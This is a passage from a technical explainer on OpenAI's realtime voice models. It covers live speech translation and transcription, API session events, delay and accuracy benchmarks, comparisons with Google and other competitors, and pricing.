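About 39% of callers would thus choose the new model and 61% the old one. Extra reasoning made almost no difference to the rating. The gap between the two models is larger than the margin of error. In an earlier edition of Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Leaderboard*, from September, GPT-Realtime-2 with minimal reasoning scored 881, plus or minus 27 points.

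The ratings don't show why people preferred the older model, but its voice, speed or answer length could be the reason. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live had the highest rating in the table but made the most mistakes with tools, so callers evidently weren't judging on accuracy alone. The French call centre's switch to GPT-Realtime-1.5 had a similar outcome.

GPT-Realtime-2 did better on tool use than on τ-Voice, probably because the tasks were shorter and involved fewer rules. It made the right final booking or order in about nine out of ten conversations. But gpt-realtime, released just over eight months earlier, did about as well.

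### Results from early customers

Zillow published the most specific result from an early customer. Its rate of successful calls rose from 69% to 95% on its hardest internal test, which it designed to provoke mistakes, according to Notebookcheck. Unsuccessful calls fell from 31% to 5%, a greater improvement than in any of the independent tests of complete service calls.

Zillow chose the test and defined success, and GPT-Realtime-2 reached 95% only after Zillow had optimized the model's instructions. The 26-point gain therefore reflects the new instructions as well as the new model. To separate the two, Zillow would have to put the same effort into the old model's instructions and rerun the test. The *τ-Elicitation* results suggest that instructions could account for a good part of the gain, since prescribed checks raised GPT-Realtime-2's robust success by 18 to 30 points without a change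 of model.

The figure is still useful to a company considering the model, because it shows what a team with a narrow task and its own test calls could achieve. τ-Voice shows how the model does with general instructions on someone else's tasks. The figure comes from a benchmark, not live calls, so it doesn't measure how many home buyers completed a search or booked a tour.

Priceline had no comparable result, only its plan for trips managed by voice.

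## GPT-Realtime-Translate: live speech translation

GPT-Realtime-Translate translates speech while the speaker is still talking, as a simultaneous interpreter does. OpenAI's launch announcement included no translation scores or delay measurements for the model, so the published evidence on its performance comes mainly from one customer and two competitors.

### Waiting for the verb

An interpreter has to balance accuracy against delay, because starting early can mean guessing how a sentence will end. This is hardest between languages that put important words in different parts of the sentence.

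In many German clauses the verb comes last. Suppose someone says, "Der Kunde sagt, dass er die Rechnung vom März letzte Woche bezahlt hat", which means "The customer says that he paid the March bill last week". The table shows the sentence as an interpreter translating it into English would hear it.

| German heard | Word for word | English the interpreter can safely add |
|---|---|---|
| Der Kunde sagt, | The customer says | "The customer says" |
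| dass er die Rechnung vom März | that he the bill from March | "that he" |
| letzte Woche | last week | Nothing yet |
| bezahlt hat. | paid has | "paid the March bill last week" |

Until the word "bezahlt" (paid), the sentence could still say that the customer disputed the bill ("bestritten"). Six words separate "er" from the verb, or about two and a half seconds at an ordinary speaking pace. If a system predicts "disputed" because most callers have complaints, it then has to correct the translation aloud, since listeners have already heard the wrong word. A caption could be changed on screen.

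Rewording can shorten the silence. An interpreter who holds back "that he" can say "The customer says that last week he" before the verb arrives. *EviSI* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how live systems reorganize and condense speech in this way to keep up.

The difficulty depends on the pair of languages. English, Spanish, French and Portuguese usually put the verb early, so even a fairly literal running translation can be acceptable. The problem is severe for Japanese, Korean and Turkish, and for German subordinate clauses, according to *GPT Realtime Translate vs Traditional Translation APIs*, a blog post by the software company MindStudio.

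Measurements of other systems show how much the extra time can improve translation quality. *A Practical Evaluation Method for Long-Form Simultaneous Speech-to-Speech Translation* (2026) compared three of them on German speech translated into English. Quality is scored with xCOMET, an automatic measure on which higher is better.

| System | Delay | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Seed LiveInterpret 2.0 (ByteDance) | 5.9 s | 88.6 |
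| SeamlessStreaming (Meta) | 3.8 s | 79.0 |
| Hibiki-Zero (Kyutai) | 3.3 s | 79.5 |

The most accurate system was also the slowest, by more than two seconds. But Hibiki-Zero was slightly faster than SeamlessStreaming and at least as accurate, so a better model can sometimes reduce the delay without reducing quality. Seed LiveInterpret's delay was 5.3 seconds from English to Chinese and 9.4 seconds from English to Japanese.

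One way to build such a system is to have the model decide when to wait. In *Learning When to Commit from Partial Speech for End-to-End Simultaneous Speech Translation* (2026), the model receives English speech in segments. After each segment, it is instructed to add only the German that has become certain, or nothing. When the audio ends, it completes the translation.

OpenAI has not explained how GPT-Realtime-Translate decides when to speak. The model waited in OpenAI's demonstration, so Microsoft's description of it as working "without segmenting or buffering" probably means that it doesn't cut the audio into separate chunks before translating. Cutting the audio could leave "letzte Woche" in one chunk and "bezahlt" in the next. OpenAI's translation guide describes no setting for the length of the wait, whereas developers can choose one for GPT-Realtime-Whisper.

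**Training on interpreters.** The reseller Opper says OpenAI trained GPT-Realtime-Translate on thousands of hours of audio from professional interpreters. This is plausible, because such recordings would show when to wait as well as what to say. But Opper gives no source, and neither OpenAI's announcement nor its model page mentions the training data, so the claim is unconfirmed.

### A translation session

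Suppose a company wants to offer its English webinar in Spanish. If listeners' browsers handle the audio, the developer's server first requests a client secret from OpenAI, specifying the model and the target language ("es" for Spanish). The client secret is a temporary password that keeps the company's permanent key out of the browser. The browser then connects to the translation endpoint over WebRTC, sending the English speech and receiving the Spanish.

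A broadcaster's server would use a WebSocket instead. It sets the language with `session.update` and sends audio with `session.input_audio_buffer.append`. The audio must have 24,000 16-bit samples a second, which comes to 48 kilobytes a second before encoding. Ordinary phone audio has 8,000 samples a second, so a server that handles calls has to convert it.

In both cases, the application has to send silence as well as speech. If it stops sending when the room goes quiet, the model won't receive the speaker's pauses and could be left waiting for more audio.

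Over a WebSocket, the results come back as three series of deltas:

| Event | Content |
|---|---|
| `session.output_audio.delta` | The translated speech |
| `session.output_transcript.delta` | The translation as text |
| `session.input_transcript.delta` | The speaker's original words as text |

A bilingual employee can use the two transcripts to check the translation afterwards, but they aren't a perfect record of the model's mistakes. According to OpenAI's entry in the Azure catalogue, the original-language transcript is optional on Azure and comes from a separate model, so a wrong word in it may not have affected the translation. The entry also lists a context window of 128,000 tokens, eight times the figure on OpenAI's own model page.

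The application ends the session with `session.close` and waits for `session.closed`. The sample code in OpenAI's guide waits up to 15 seconds. Disconnecting early would be especially harmful in a sentence like the German one, because the verb is among the last words to arrive.

If a developer tells GPT-Realtime-2 to interpret instead, it may answer a question such as "Can you hear me?" rather than translate it. But a voice agent can follow written instructions, for example to leave product names in English or to address German customers with the formal "Sie". In the guide's examples of a translation session, the developer sets only the model and the target language. A voice agent can also ask someone to repeat an unclear account number, which a continuous translator can't do because it doesn't take turns. For a short exchange full of technical terms, that control may be worth the wait at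 the end of each turn.

### Thirteen output languages

OpenAI's announcement and model page don't name the 13 languages that the model can speak. Two companies that offer the model have published lists, and they agree on twelve:

- English, Spanish, Portuguese, French, German and Italian
- Russian, Hindi and Indonesian
- Chinese, Japanese and Korean

Wiro lists Vietnamese as the thirteenth language, while BibiGPT's *OpenAI Realtime Translate API* lists Arabic. A developer who needs either should test it before promising it to customers.

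OpenAI hasn't explained why the model understands more than 70 languages but speaks only 13. One likely reason is that speaking a language well is harder than understanding it. A model can often work out what someone means despite an unfamiliar accent or a missed word. When it speaks, it has to pronounce every word correctly and sound natural throughout the session, and native listeners easily notice when it doesn't.

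The difference matters little for a broadcast. A lecturer can speak any of the 70 languages, and the audience can listen in any of the 13, which gives roughly 900 combinations. A conversation needs translation in both directions, so both people's languages must be among the 13. That leaves 78 pairs:

$$\frac{13 \times 12}{2} = 78$$

Tamil and Telugu, for example, appear on neither list of output languages. To reply to a Tamil-speaking customer, a company could have a text model translate the employee's words and a text-to-speech model read the translation aloud. Half of the conversation would then go through a cascade, with the delays that causes.

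### Counting sessions

Each session produces one language. OpenAI's guide estimates how many sessions a group needs:

$$\text{sessions} \approx \text{active speaker tracks} \times \text{target languages}$$

Taken literally, this formula would require 2 × 2 = 4 sessions for a call between a Spanish speaker and an English speaker. The call needs only two, because each speaker's words have to be translated only into the other's language. For conversations, the second number should therefore be the number of languages that each speaker's words have to be translated into.

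A meeting of four people, each speaking a different one of the 13 languages, needs 4 × 3 = 12 sessions, because each person's speech has to be translated into the other three languages. With eight people, two for each language, it needs 8 × 3 = 24.

| Event | Speaker tracks | Translations of each | Sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call between two people | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Four people, four languages, all microphones translated | 4 | 3 | 12 |
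| Eight people, four languages, all microphones translated | 8 | 3 | 24 |
| Four languages, only the current speaker translated | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The lowest paid tier's limit of about 50 streams is enough to run four of the twelve-session meetings at once. The setup in the last row allows many more, because people in an orderly meeting mostly speak one at a time. However, the developer would have to switch the sessions to each new speaker, and might lose a first word or an interruption.

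The number of sessions also depends on where they run. A webinar with 300 people listening in three languages needs 300 sessions if each browser opens its own, but only three if a server opens one per language and sends the results to everyone. OpenAI recommends the server design for larger rooms and says the browser design can suit small ones.

### Evidence from customers and competitors

The most specific customer result came from BolnaAI, which builds voice software for India. Its co-founder Prateek Sachan said that in Hindi, Tamil and Telugu the model "delivered 12.5% lower Word Error Rates than any other model we tested", according to ChatAI's *OpenAI Unveils AI Voice Models That Can Talk, Translate, and Transcribe Live*.

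It isn't clear whether 12.5% is a relative or an absolute difference. If the best rival had a word error rate of 20%, GPT-Realtime-Translate's would be 17.5% if the difference is relative and 7.5% if it is absolute. Sachan's statement also omits the names of the other models and the amount of audio tested. The result would mean less if BolnaAI tested only older or cheaper models against it.

Word error rate is a poor measure of translation in any case, because it counts every departure from a reference text as an error, and most sentences have several good translations. Suppose the reference for part of the German sentence is "he paid the March bill last week":

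| Translation | Wrong words | Word error rate | Correct meaning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "he settled the March invoice last week" | 2 of 7 | 29% | Yes |
| "he disputed the March bill last week" | 1 of 7 | 14% | No |

Word error rate can therefore give a wrong translation a better score than a correct one. BolnaAI may have avoided this problem by measuring only the transcript of the original speech, which is what word error rate is normally used for. Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI's New Model Translates 70+ Languages in Realtime Speech* adds that BolnaAI also found lower fallback rates. In voice agents, a fallback is usually the stock reply given when the software can't work out what the caller wants. Both measures would suggest that the model recognizes Indian speech well, but neither would establish that it translates well.

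OpenAI gave no results from the trial by the telecoms company Deutsche Telekom. It wrote only that shorter delays and greater fluency "can" make conversations across languages feel more natural. A useful result would compare the share of customers who had their problem solved through the translator with the share among those who spoke to someone in their own language.

**Vimeo** demonstrated the model by translating a product education video as it played, so that customers abroad wouldn't have to wait for a separate version. This is easier than translating a support call because the audience only listens, so a delay of several seconds does little harm, and such videos tend to have clear sound and one speaker at a time. Vimeo could also translate a finished video in advance, with access to each full sentence, so the live model's main benefit here is that nobody has to prepare a translation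 beforehand.

#### Two tests by rivals

Two companies with competing products have tested GPT-Realtime-Translate. One of them, VoiceFrom, compared five systems, including its own, using a method Saleh describes in *Benchmarking five live translation systems with an open-source eval harness*. The method scores accuracy with GEMBA-MQM, in which a language model looks for translation errors and grades them by severity. It measures delay by ear-voice span, a term from the study of human interpreters for how far the translation trails the original.

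VoiceFrom's product was more accurate than OpenAI's in six of eight language pairs, but OpenAI's was faster, with a median delay of 5.4 seconds compared with 7.3. Google Meet was faster than both but by far the least accurate. VoiceFrom chose the languages and recordings, and it benefits from the result, but it published the testing software, so others can repeat the comparison with their own audio.

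The second test came from Gradium, which launched its own translation model. Gradium used private recordings of everyday conversation about topics such as work and travel, and scored the translations with BLEU and MetricX. BLEU counts how many short runs of words match a reference translation, so it has a similar weakness to word error rate. MetricX is a model trained on people's ratings of translations, and Gradium itself notes that it agrees more closely with human judgment than BLEU does.

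Gradium's model beat GPT-Realtime-Translate on BLEU, but the two were comparable on MetricX, according to gmagazine. The test is therefore weak evidence that Gradium's model translates better. Gradium's model beat Google's Gemini 3.5 Live Translate on both measures, which suggests that OpenAI's model also beat Google's on these recordings.

Neither measure was designed for interpreting. Yan and colleagues point out that scores made for written translation may not distinguish sensible shortening from a mistake. If a speaker says "what I would basically like to suggest at this point is that we wait", a good interpreter might say "I suggest we wait". Yan and colleagues' method, developed with professional interpreters, checks whether the translation preserves the events and the logic that connects them, among other things.

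Academic studies of interpreting software may also miss a model like OpenAI's, which is sold through an API and isn't part of a finished product until a developer builds one. *Machine interpreting competitiveness* (Ding, 2026) compared systems for English and Chinese but included only finished, publicly available products that provided text in both languages.

For now, a company would learn most by testing the model on its own recordings. OpenAI recommends having bilingual people review the output, because automatic scores miss errors that users notice. Its suggested tests include phone numbers and currency, speakers who mix languages, and whether the translated voice stays the same. OpenAI also distinguishes the delay before the first translated sound from the delay at the end of an utterance, and Google's rival models show why both measurements are needed.

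### Live translation from Google and others

Google released Gemini 3.5 Live Translate in June 2026, a month after OpenAI's model. It too translates continuously and detects more than 70 languages automatically. Google's *Fluid, natural voice translation with Gemini 3.5 Live Translate* says the translated voice keeps the speaker's intonation, pace and pitch, and stays "just a few seconds behind".

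The clearest difference is in language coverage. Google says its model supports more than 2,000 language combinations in a single Google Meet call. Seventy languages form 2,415 pairs, so that figure is consistent with a model that can translate into about as many languages as it can translate from. OpenAI's 13 output languages allow 78 two-way pairs. Meet's earlier translation feature supported only five languages and always translated to or from English.

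Google also put the model in the Google Translate app, where anyone with headphones can use it, while OpenAI offered GPT-Realtime-Translate only to developers. The ride-hailing company Grab was testing Google's model for calls between drivers and travellers. Grab's users make more than 10 million voice calls a month, but Google didn't say how many the trial covered.

Developers set a target language for both models. Google's model also has a setting that determines whether it repeats speech already in that language or stays silent, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.5 Live Translate*. The setting helps in a meeting where someone switches to English for a sentence and the listeners have chosen English. OpenAI's guide describes no equivalent.

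Google has been more open about its model's faults. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate) Model Card* (2026) warns that the translated voice may shift after a long pause, change gender, or stay the same when several people speak in quick succession. The model can also misidentify the language when a speaker has a foreign accent or switches languages quickly. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (2026), an August update, no longer mentions gender changes but keeps the other warnings.

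A successor arrived on 2 December 2026, when Li and Crew (2026), in *Introducing Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate*, announced it together with a new conversational model. Google began adding it to Translate and Meet, as McNeal (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Live*, reported. Google DeepMind compared the two generations on 1,500 pieces of speech in 12 language pairs, and GeekRadar's *Google Translate starts speaking sooner* (2026) gives the results:

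| Measure | Gemini 3.5 Live Translate | Gemini 4 Live Translate |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before the first translated sound | 3.20 s | 1.83 s |
| Average delay of each translated word | 4.00 s | 4.81 s |
| Translation quality, from 0 to 1 | 0.54 | 0.64 |

The new model starts translating sooner but then lags further behind the speaker. The first figure measures the delay from when the speaker begins, and the second measures the delay from the end of each original word to the start of its translation. Google reports better results for languages with very different word order, such as English and Hindi, so the longer delay may come from waiting for words that come late in a sentence, like the German verb. The quality score is based on an automatic count of errors, so 64% is not the share of words translated correctly.

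Buyers, or at least their advisers, disagree about which delay matters most. The software developer Fora Soft's *Real time speech translation vendor benchmarks* argues that it is the delay before the first translated word, and that listeners start talking over the translation after two seconds. Gemini 4 is a clear improvement by that standard. An early sound also reassures people that the system is working.

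In a conversation, however, nobody can answer properly until the translation ends. If the last words of a question and its reply each arrive 4.81 seconds late, the person who asked waits almost ten seconds longer than they would without an interpreter. A pause starts to sound reluctant at just 700 ms, though people who know they are using a translator probably make allowances. Gemini 4 could feel slower in conversation than the model it replaced.

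These delays can't be compared directly with the 5.4 seconds VoiceFrom measured for GPT-Realtime-Translate, because the two companies used different recordings. Establishing which model is faster would require OpenAI to publish its own figures or someone to run both models on the same speech.

Other suppliers publish less. Fora Soft says Meta has reproducible test results for SeamlessM4T-v2, a model related to SeamlessStreaming. DeepL relies on its reputation for written translation, and the event-interpreting companies KUDO and Interprefy make claims without naming a test set.

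*Machine interpreting tools comparison* tested two older products at a live event and found the delay hard to tolerate. One of them, Wordly, took 42 seconds to begin translating a speech in Senegalese French. With both products, listeners often heard about one slide when the speaker was already on the next. Wordly also sped up its voice to catch up, which the reviewers found exhausting. They advised audiences to read the translated text instead of listening to it.

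## GPT-Realtime-Whisper: live transcription, and the model that followed it

OpenAI suggests GPT-Realtime-Whisper for captions at meetings, lessons and broadcasts, for notes taken while people are still talking, and for faster follow-up after sales or healthcare calls. Unlike the Whisper model of 2022, it produces text continuously. Less than three months after releasing it, OpenAI introduced a successor, GPT-Live-Transcribe, which it now recommends first.

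### Why early text may change

A model transcribing a finished recording can use the words both before and after an unclear sound, but a live model has to write before the speaker has finished. This difference affects the design of the French company Mistral's newest speech models, described in *Voxtral Transcribe 3*. The model for recordings processes the sound in both directions, while the live model uses only the sound so far, with an adjustable delay.

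Suppose a homeowner tells an insurer, "They repaired the whole roof". "Whole" and "hole" sound the same.

| Speech so far | Live caption with almost no delay |
|---|---|
| "They repaired the" | They repaired the |
| A word that could be "hole" or "whole" | They repaired the hole |
| "roof" | They repaired the whole roof |

If someone says "They repaired the whole roof", the model may write "hole" because "They repaired the hole" makes sense until the next word arrives. A model that waited half a second longer would receive "roof" before writing "hole" and could avoid the mistake. A reader can overlook an error that the caption later corrects, but software that acts on the first version could record the repair of a hole instead of a whole roof.

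Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Text Benchmarking Methodology* uses the usual terms, "partial" for a transcript that may still change and "final" for one that will not.

Alibaba measured how delay affects accuracy in the *Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR Technical Report* (2026). Errors fell steadily as the delay rose, and were lowest when the model had the whole recording. When text appeared within 300 ms, the error rate was about 13.6% higher for English and 15.1% higher for Chinese than with the whole recording. These are relative increases, so a model that made 50 errors per thousand English words on recordings would make about 57 live. According to the *Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR Technical Report* (2026), the next version still shows provisional text and revises it. Once the speaker stops, it goes over the complete utterance to produce the final text.

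### A transcription session

With GPT-Realtime-Whisper, the homeowner's sentence would pass through these steps:

1. The application opens a connection and sends `session.update`, with the session type "transcription", the model's name and, if it knows it, the language.
2. It sends the sound in small pieces with `input_audio_buffer.append`. Sample code from OpenAI uses pieces of 9,600 bytes, each a fifth of a second long.
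3. While the homeowner is talking, the service returns `conversation.item.input_audio_transcription.delta` events. Each contains some new text and an item ID, such as `item_003`.
4. When the homeowner stops, the application sends `input_audio_buffer.commit` to end the turn. The service confirms this with `input_audio_buffer.committed`, which includes the turn's item ID.
5. The final transcript arrives in `conversation.item.input_audio_transcription.completed`, with the same ID.

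The application needs the IDs because final transcripts can arrive out of order. If a long question and a one-word answer are separate turns, the answer's transcript may arrive first. An application that saved transcripts as they arrived would then put the answer before the question.

OpenAI also tells developers to decide how the screen should change when a later delta corrects earlier text. In its sample event, a delta contains only the new text and doesn't mark which earlier words it replaces. The simplest solution is to show deltas as provisional, perhaps in grey, and replace the whole turn with the final transcript when it arrives. A company that keeps records should save only the final version.

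The model can output up to 2,000 tokens, according to OpenAI. That is roughly 1,500 English words, or ten minutes of speech. If the limit applies to each turn, an application that transcribes a lecture should end turns regularly instead of waiting for the speaker to finish. An account in the lowest paid tier can run about 100 live streams at once, twice as many as with GPT-Realtime-Translate, and one in the highest tier can run about 1,300.

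### The five delay settings

GPT-Realtime-Whisper has five settings for how long it waits for more sound before it produces text. OpenAI suggests a use for each:

| Setting | Suggested use |
|---|---|
| minimal | Interactions where speed matters most |
| low | Live captions |
| medium | A balance of speed and accuracy |
| high | Work where accuracy matters more than immediate display |
| xhigh | Work that can tolerate the longest delay |

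OpenAI doesn't give a delay in milliseconds for any of these settings, because the exact delay can vary with the model's configuration. It advises developers to measure the delay on their own audio. Developers can therefore tell from the names which setting should be faster, but not whether captions will appear within, say, half a second.

Whatever the setting, the network adds to the wait, and so does any silence the application requires before it commits a turn.

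*Beyond Word Error Rate* gives a rough idea of the total delay. In its tests of October and November 2026, with mostly default settings, the median wait from the end of the audio to the final text was about 750 ms for both GPT-Realtime-Whisper and its successor. Several rivals took less than 400 ms. A caption reader would hardly notice the difference, because most of the sentence is already on screen. The delay matters more in a cascade if the text model has to wait for the final transcript. The whole *Voice-Light* system took about as long to produce the first sound of its reply as the two OpenAI models took to deliver the final text.

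OpenAI warns against choosing a setting based only on tests with synthetic speech. Its list of test material includes phone audio, accents, background noise and long sessions. It also recommends counting empty, cut-off and late transcripts separately from word error rate, since a transcript missing its last few words can still look complete.

### Vocabulary, turn detection and speaker labels

GPT-Realtime-Whisper doesn't accept a text prompt, so developers can't give it a list of product names or medicines to expect. The only hint they can give is the language. This is a drawback for a company whose product came out after September 2024, when the model's knowledge ends. Developers who move from an older model may not realise that their word list no longer has an effect. Pipecat, an open-source toolkit for voice agents, removes the prompt and logs a warning when a developer selects GPT-Realtime-Whisper.

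#### Conflicting descriptions of turn detection

OpenAI says developers must leave turn detection out of the session's settings or set it to `null`. But Bolna, the voice software company that tested GPT-Realtime-Translate in Indian languages, tells its customers that GPT-Realtime-Whisper has voice activity detection "built in" and detects when speech starts and ends.

The service's behaviour supports OpenAI's current guide. In the forum thread *Gpt-realtime-whisper rejects turn_detection despite docs showing it as the canonical example*, a developer copied a configuration that included turn detection from an earlier version of the guide. The service rejected it with the message "Turn detection is not supported for this transcription model". Without that setting, the session returned deltas but never a final transcript. The same configuration worked with gpt-4o-transcribe. A reply confirmed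 that the application has to commit each turn itself.

Bolna may have relied on the earlier guide, or its own platform may detect turns and commit them for the customer, which would make the feature part of Bolna's product rather than OpenAI's model.

By default, Pipecat detects the end of speech on the developer's side and then sends the commit, which suits GPT-Realtime-Whisper. Another mode leaves detection to OpenAI's server, for models that support it. If a developer chose that mode with GPT-Realtime-Whisper and the server's default settings, neither side would end the turn, and the final transcript wouldn't arrive.

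Developers should use their detector only to time the commit and should keep sending all the audio, because dropping what the detector classes as silence can increase errors. *Beyond Word Error Rate* reports that an open version of Whisper had a word error rate of 51.4% on whispered English when a detector removed the supposed silence, compared with 10.1% when the model received everything.

#### Timestamps and speakers

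OpenAI doesn't guarantee timestamps, speaker labels or confidence scores with GPT-Realtime-Whisper. It tells developers to check which of these are available before launch and to have a fallback. On a phone call, the application may not need speaker labels, because the two people's voices often arrive on separate tracks and it can transcribe each in its own session. Telling speakers apart is harder when a meeting room has a single microphone. In that case, developers can record the meeting and send the file to gpt-4o-transcribe-diarize, which labels speakers but doesn't work in the Realtime API.

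Two of OpenAI's other workarounds rely on models that are due to shut down in February 2027. OpenAI's *Migrate from Whisper to GPT-Transcribe and GPT-Live-Transcribe* (2026) recommends staying with the API version of Whisper for subtitles with built-in timing, and the forum reply suggested gpt-4o-transcribe for automatic turn detection.

### GPT-Live-Transcribe

OpenAI released GPT-Live-Transcribe on 28 July 2026, together with GPT-Transcribe, which is mainly for completed recordings. The live model's most useful addition is context, which a developer can supply by describing the recording in a sentence, listing keywords that may come up and naming several expected languages. For the homeowner's call, the description could be "an insurance claim for roof repairs", the keywords could include the builder's name, and the languages could be English and Spanish.

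The keywords are hints, and the model doesn't have to use them. It may also write a keyword nobody said. A clinic that lists "metoprolol", for instance, should check that the word doesn't appear when a patient says "metoclopramide". OpenAI recommends testing for this, and comparing the new model with and without hints to find out how much of any improvement comes from the hints. The service rejects the whole session update if a keyword contains a line break or an angle bracket.

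OpenAI's *GPT-Live-Transcribe and GPT-Transcribe* reports that giving the model a description as context raised its "semantic accuracy" from 38.5% to 44.6% on the company's own benchmark for context-dependent speech.

OpenAI also compared the two live models on Common Voice, a public collection of recordings of volunteers reading sentences aloud, and on a second set of what it calls real-world audio.

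| Recordings | GPT-Realtime-Whisper | GPT-Live-Transcribe | Fewer errors per 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Voice, 22 languages | 20.33% | 19.70% | 0.6 |
| Real-world audio, nine languages | 11.65% | 9.60% | 2.1 |

On Common Voice, both models made about 20 errors per hundred words, with the new model making one fewer error in about every 160 words. The gain was larger on real-world audio, where the new model made about ten errors per hundred words instead of twelve. At an ordinary speaking pace, that means about three fewer corrections a minute.

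OpenAI's announcement doesn't define its measure, "transcription error rate". The figures in the last column are based on the assumption that it counts words, but for languages such as Chinese it may count characters. The new model could also do worse in some language without the averages showing it.

*Beyond Word Error Rate* found less difference between the models in English:

| English recordings | GPT-Realtime-Whisper | GPT-Live-Transcribe |
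|---|---|---|
| Quiet room, compared with the script | 8.2% | 7.3% |
| Quiet room, compared with what the speaker said | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Fan running, compared with the script | 4.6% | 3.6% |
| Whispered, compared with the script | 8.9% | 8.8% |

The first two rows differ because the speaker sometimes repeated a word or departed from the script. In the quiet room, both models got wrong or left out the same share of script words, but the older one wrote more extra words. GPT-Live-Transcribe apparently omits more of the speaker's slips, which suits a text message better than a legal record. The recordings come from one person, and the test didn't focus on OpenAI's new context features. Still, the results suggest that a company that works in English and has no special vocabulary has little reason to expect a large improvement.

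The new model may even be worse for some users. GPT-Realtime-Whisper had the lowest error rate of all eleven systems in Urdu, at 12.3%. GPT-Live-Transcribe wrote at least part of 3 of the 20 Urdu clips in Devanagari, the writing system used for Hindi. In English, it also spelled out 45% of the numbers that were digits in the script, writing "seven" for "7", for example. An application that searches the transcript for an order number has to allow for both forms.

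In June, OpenAI's transcription guide recommended GPT-Realtime-Whisper for the shortest delay, but it now recommends starting with GPT-Live-Transcribe. To switch, developers only need to replace the model's name and change the single language setting to a list. The events, item IDs and five delay settings stay the same. OpenAI's *GPT-Live-Transcribe* page lists the same price per minute as for the old model. The application must still end each turn, and the new model doesn't return word timestamps, speaker labels or confidence scores.

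GPT-Transcribe also works in the Realtime API, but only over a WebSocket and only after the application commits a turn. It uses earlier turns as context and can report the language it detects. OpenAI recommends it where accuracy matters more than seeing text during the turn. An insurer, for example, could use it for a spoken policy number and use GPT-Live-Transcribe for captions. The text may still arrive in pieces (deltas), but that doesn't mean the model is transcribing live.

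### Independent tests of live transcription

In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a streaming test with about eight hours of English speech. Half of the score comes from requests to voice agents, and the rest from European Parliament speeches and company earnings calls. The test plays the audio at normal speed and uses a separate detector to identify when speech has ended. Where a model allows it, the test software then requests the final transcript, much as an application does with GPT-Realtime-Whisper. The table shows the word error rates of the first text after speech ended and of the final transcript.

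| Live model, June 2026 | First text | Final transcript |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 Realtime | 3.65% | 3.64% |
| Cartesia Ink-2, with an outside turn detector | 4.33% | 3.66% |
| GPT-Realtime-Whisper | 7.5% | 5.1% |
| Mistral Voxtral Mini Transcribe Realtime | 9.6% | 5.3% |
| Deepgram Nova-3 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Deepgram Flux | 7.4% | 7.4% |

GPT-Realtime-Whisper was in the middle of this group. It improved by 2.4 points between the first text and the final transcript, compared with an average of about 0.7 for all the models. The first text often lags behind the speaker, so some of that gain may come from adding missing words rather than correcting errors. Either way, an application that acts before the final transcript takes a bigger risk with this model than with ElevenLabs'.

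A fast model could also be accurate. ElevenLabs' model returned a final transcript after 0.14 seconds and made half as many errors as Deepgram Flux, which was the fastest at 0.02 seconds. No model led on all three kinds of speech. ElevenLabs had the fewest errors on voice-agent requests, AssemblyAI on parliamentary speeches and Cartesia on earnings calls.

Newer rivals have since done better. In August, Google's Gemini 3.5 Transcribe Live had an error rate of 4.0% and a delay of 0.40 seconds, according to a report by 24/7 Wall St. (2026). SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok Voice Transcribe 2.0* (2026) ranked the company's model first among 32 streaming models in September. Microsoft AI's *MAI Transcribe 2* also claims first place, with an error rate of 2.5%, about half of GPT-Realtime-Whisper's in June. The two first-place claims probably date from different times.

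Features matter as well as scores when choosing a model. Microsoft's streaming model can't take vocabulary hints, so GPT-Live-Transcribe could still do better on a call full of unusual names. Mistral's latest live model detects the end of a turn, so developers wouldn't have to handle that themselves, as they do with both OpenAI models.

The ranking also changes with the kind of audio. In *Beyond Word Error Rate*, Zoom's live model had an error rate of 7.4% in a quiet room, almost as low as GPT-Live-Transcribe's, but 34.7% on whispered English. In a larger test with 107 whispering speakers, Zoom's error rate was 25.0%, compared with 2.1% for each of the OpenAI models. Someone who dictates quietly in a shared office or library would notice the difference.

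OpenAI's models also did well when the language changed. The researchers joined an English clip to one in another language and told each system to expect only English. Gemini, Deepgram and an open version of Whisper lost the other language in 86 to 99% of the recordings, while the two OpenAI models lost it in at most 20%. The language in these recordings changed after a pause. Real speakers often switch in the middle of a sentence, which is probably harder.

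None of the systems performed well with several people talking in the background. Their error rates in that test ranged from 38.7% to 94.9%, mostly because they left out words. A company that wants captions for a busy reception desk may gain more from a better microphone than from a different model.

Error rates from the two studies aren't comparable. Deepgram Nova-3 scored 6.7% in one and 13.6% in the other. The studies used different audio, and *Beyond Word Error Rate* counted "seven" instead of "7" as an error, while Artificial Analysis doesn't.

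### Tests on recorded files

Artificial Analysis ranks models for finished recordings separately. GPT-Realtime-Whisper and GPT-Live-Transcribe aren't in that ranking, so OpenAI's entry to compare is GPT-Transcribe. Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Text AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* lists these results, among others:

| Model for recordings | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| Alibaba Fun-Realtime-ASR-preview | 1.7% |
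| ElevenLabs Scribe v3 | 1.9% |
| Microsoft MAI-Transcribe-2 | 2.0% |
| Google Gemini 3.5 Transcribe | 2.6% |
| GPT-Transcribe | 3.3% |
| GPT-4o Transcribe | 4.0% |

GPT-Transcribe makes about seven fewer errors per thousand words than GPT-4o Transcribe, but about fourteen more than ElevenLabs' model. When OpenAI released it, The Decoder's *GPT Transcribe improves on its predecessor but can't catch ElevenLabs* noted that models from ElevenLabs, Google and Mistral already had lower error rates.

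Both rankings use the same eight hours of speech, so comparing them shows roughly how much less accurate live transcription is. ElevenLabs' Scribe v2 had an error rate of 2.2% on recordings and 3.6% live. Google's two models scored 2.6% and 4.0%, respectively. A company that needs both captions and a reliable record can therefore use a live model during the call, then transcribe the recording for its files.

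## What a live conversation costs

OpenAI charges for GPT-Realtime-2 by the token and for the other two models by the minute. An hour of captions therefore always costs the same. The price of a ten-minute call to a voice agent can vary about sixfold, mainly because OpenAI charges again for the earlier conversation at every turn, sometimes at the full rate and sometimes at a large discount.

### Prices at release

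OpenAI lists these prices for GPT-Realtime-2, per million tokens:

| | Input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | $32.00 | $0.40 | $64.00 |
| Text | $4.00 | $0.40 | $24.00 |
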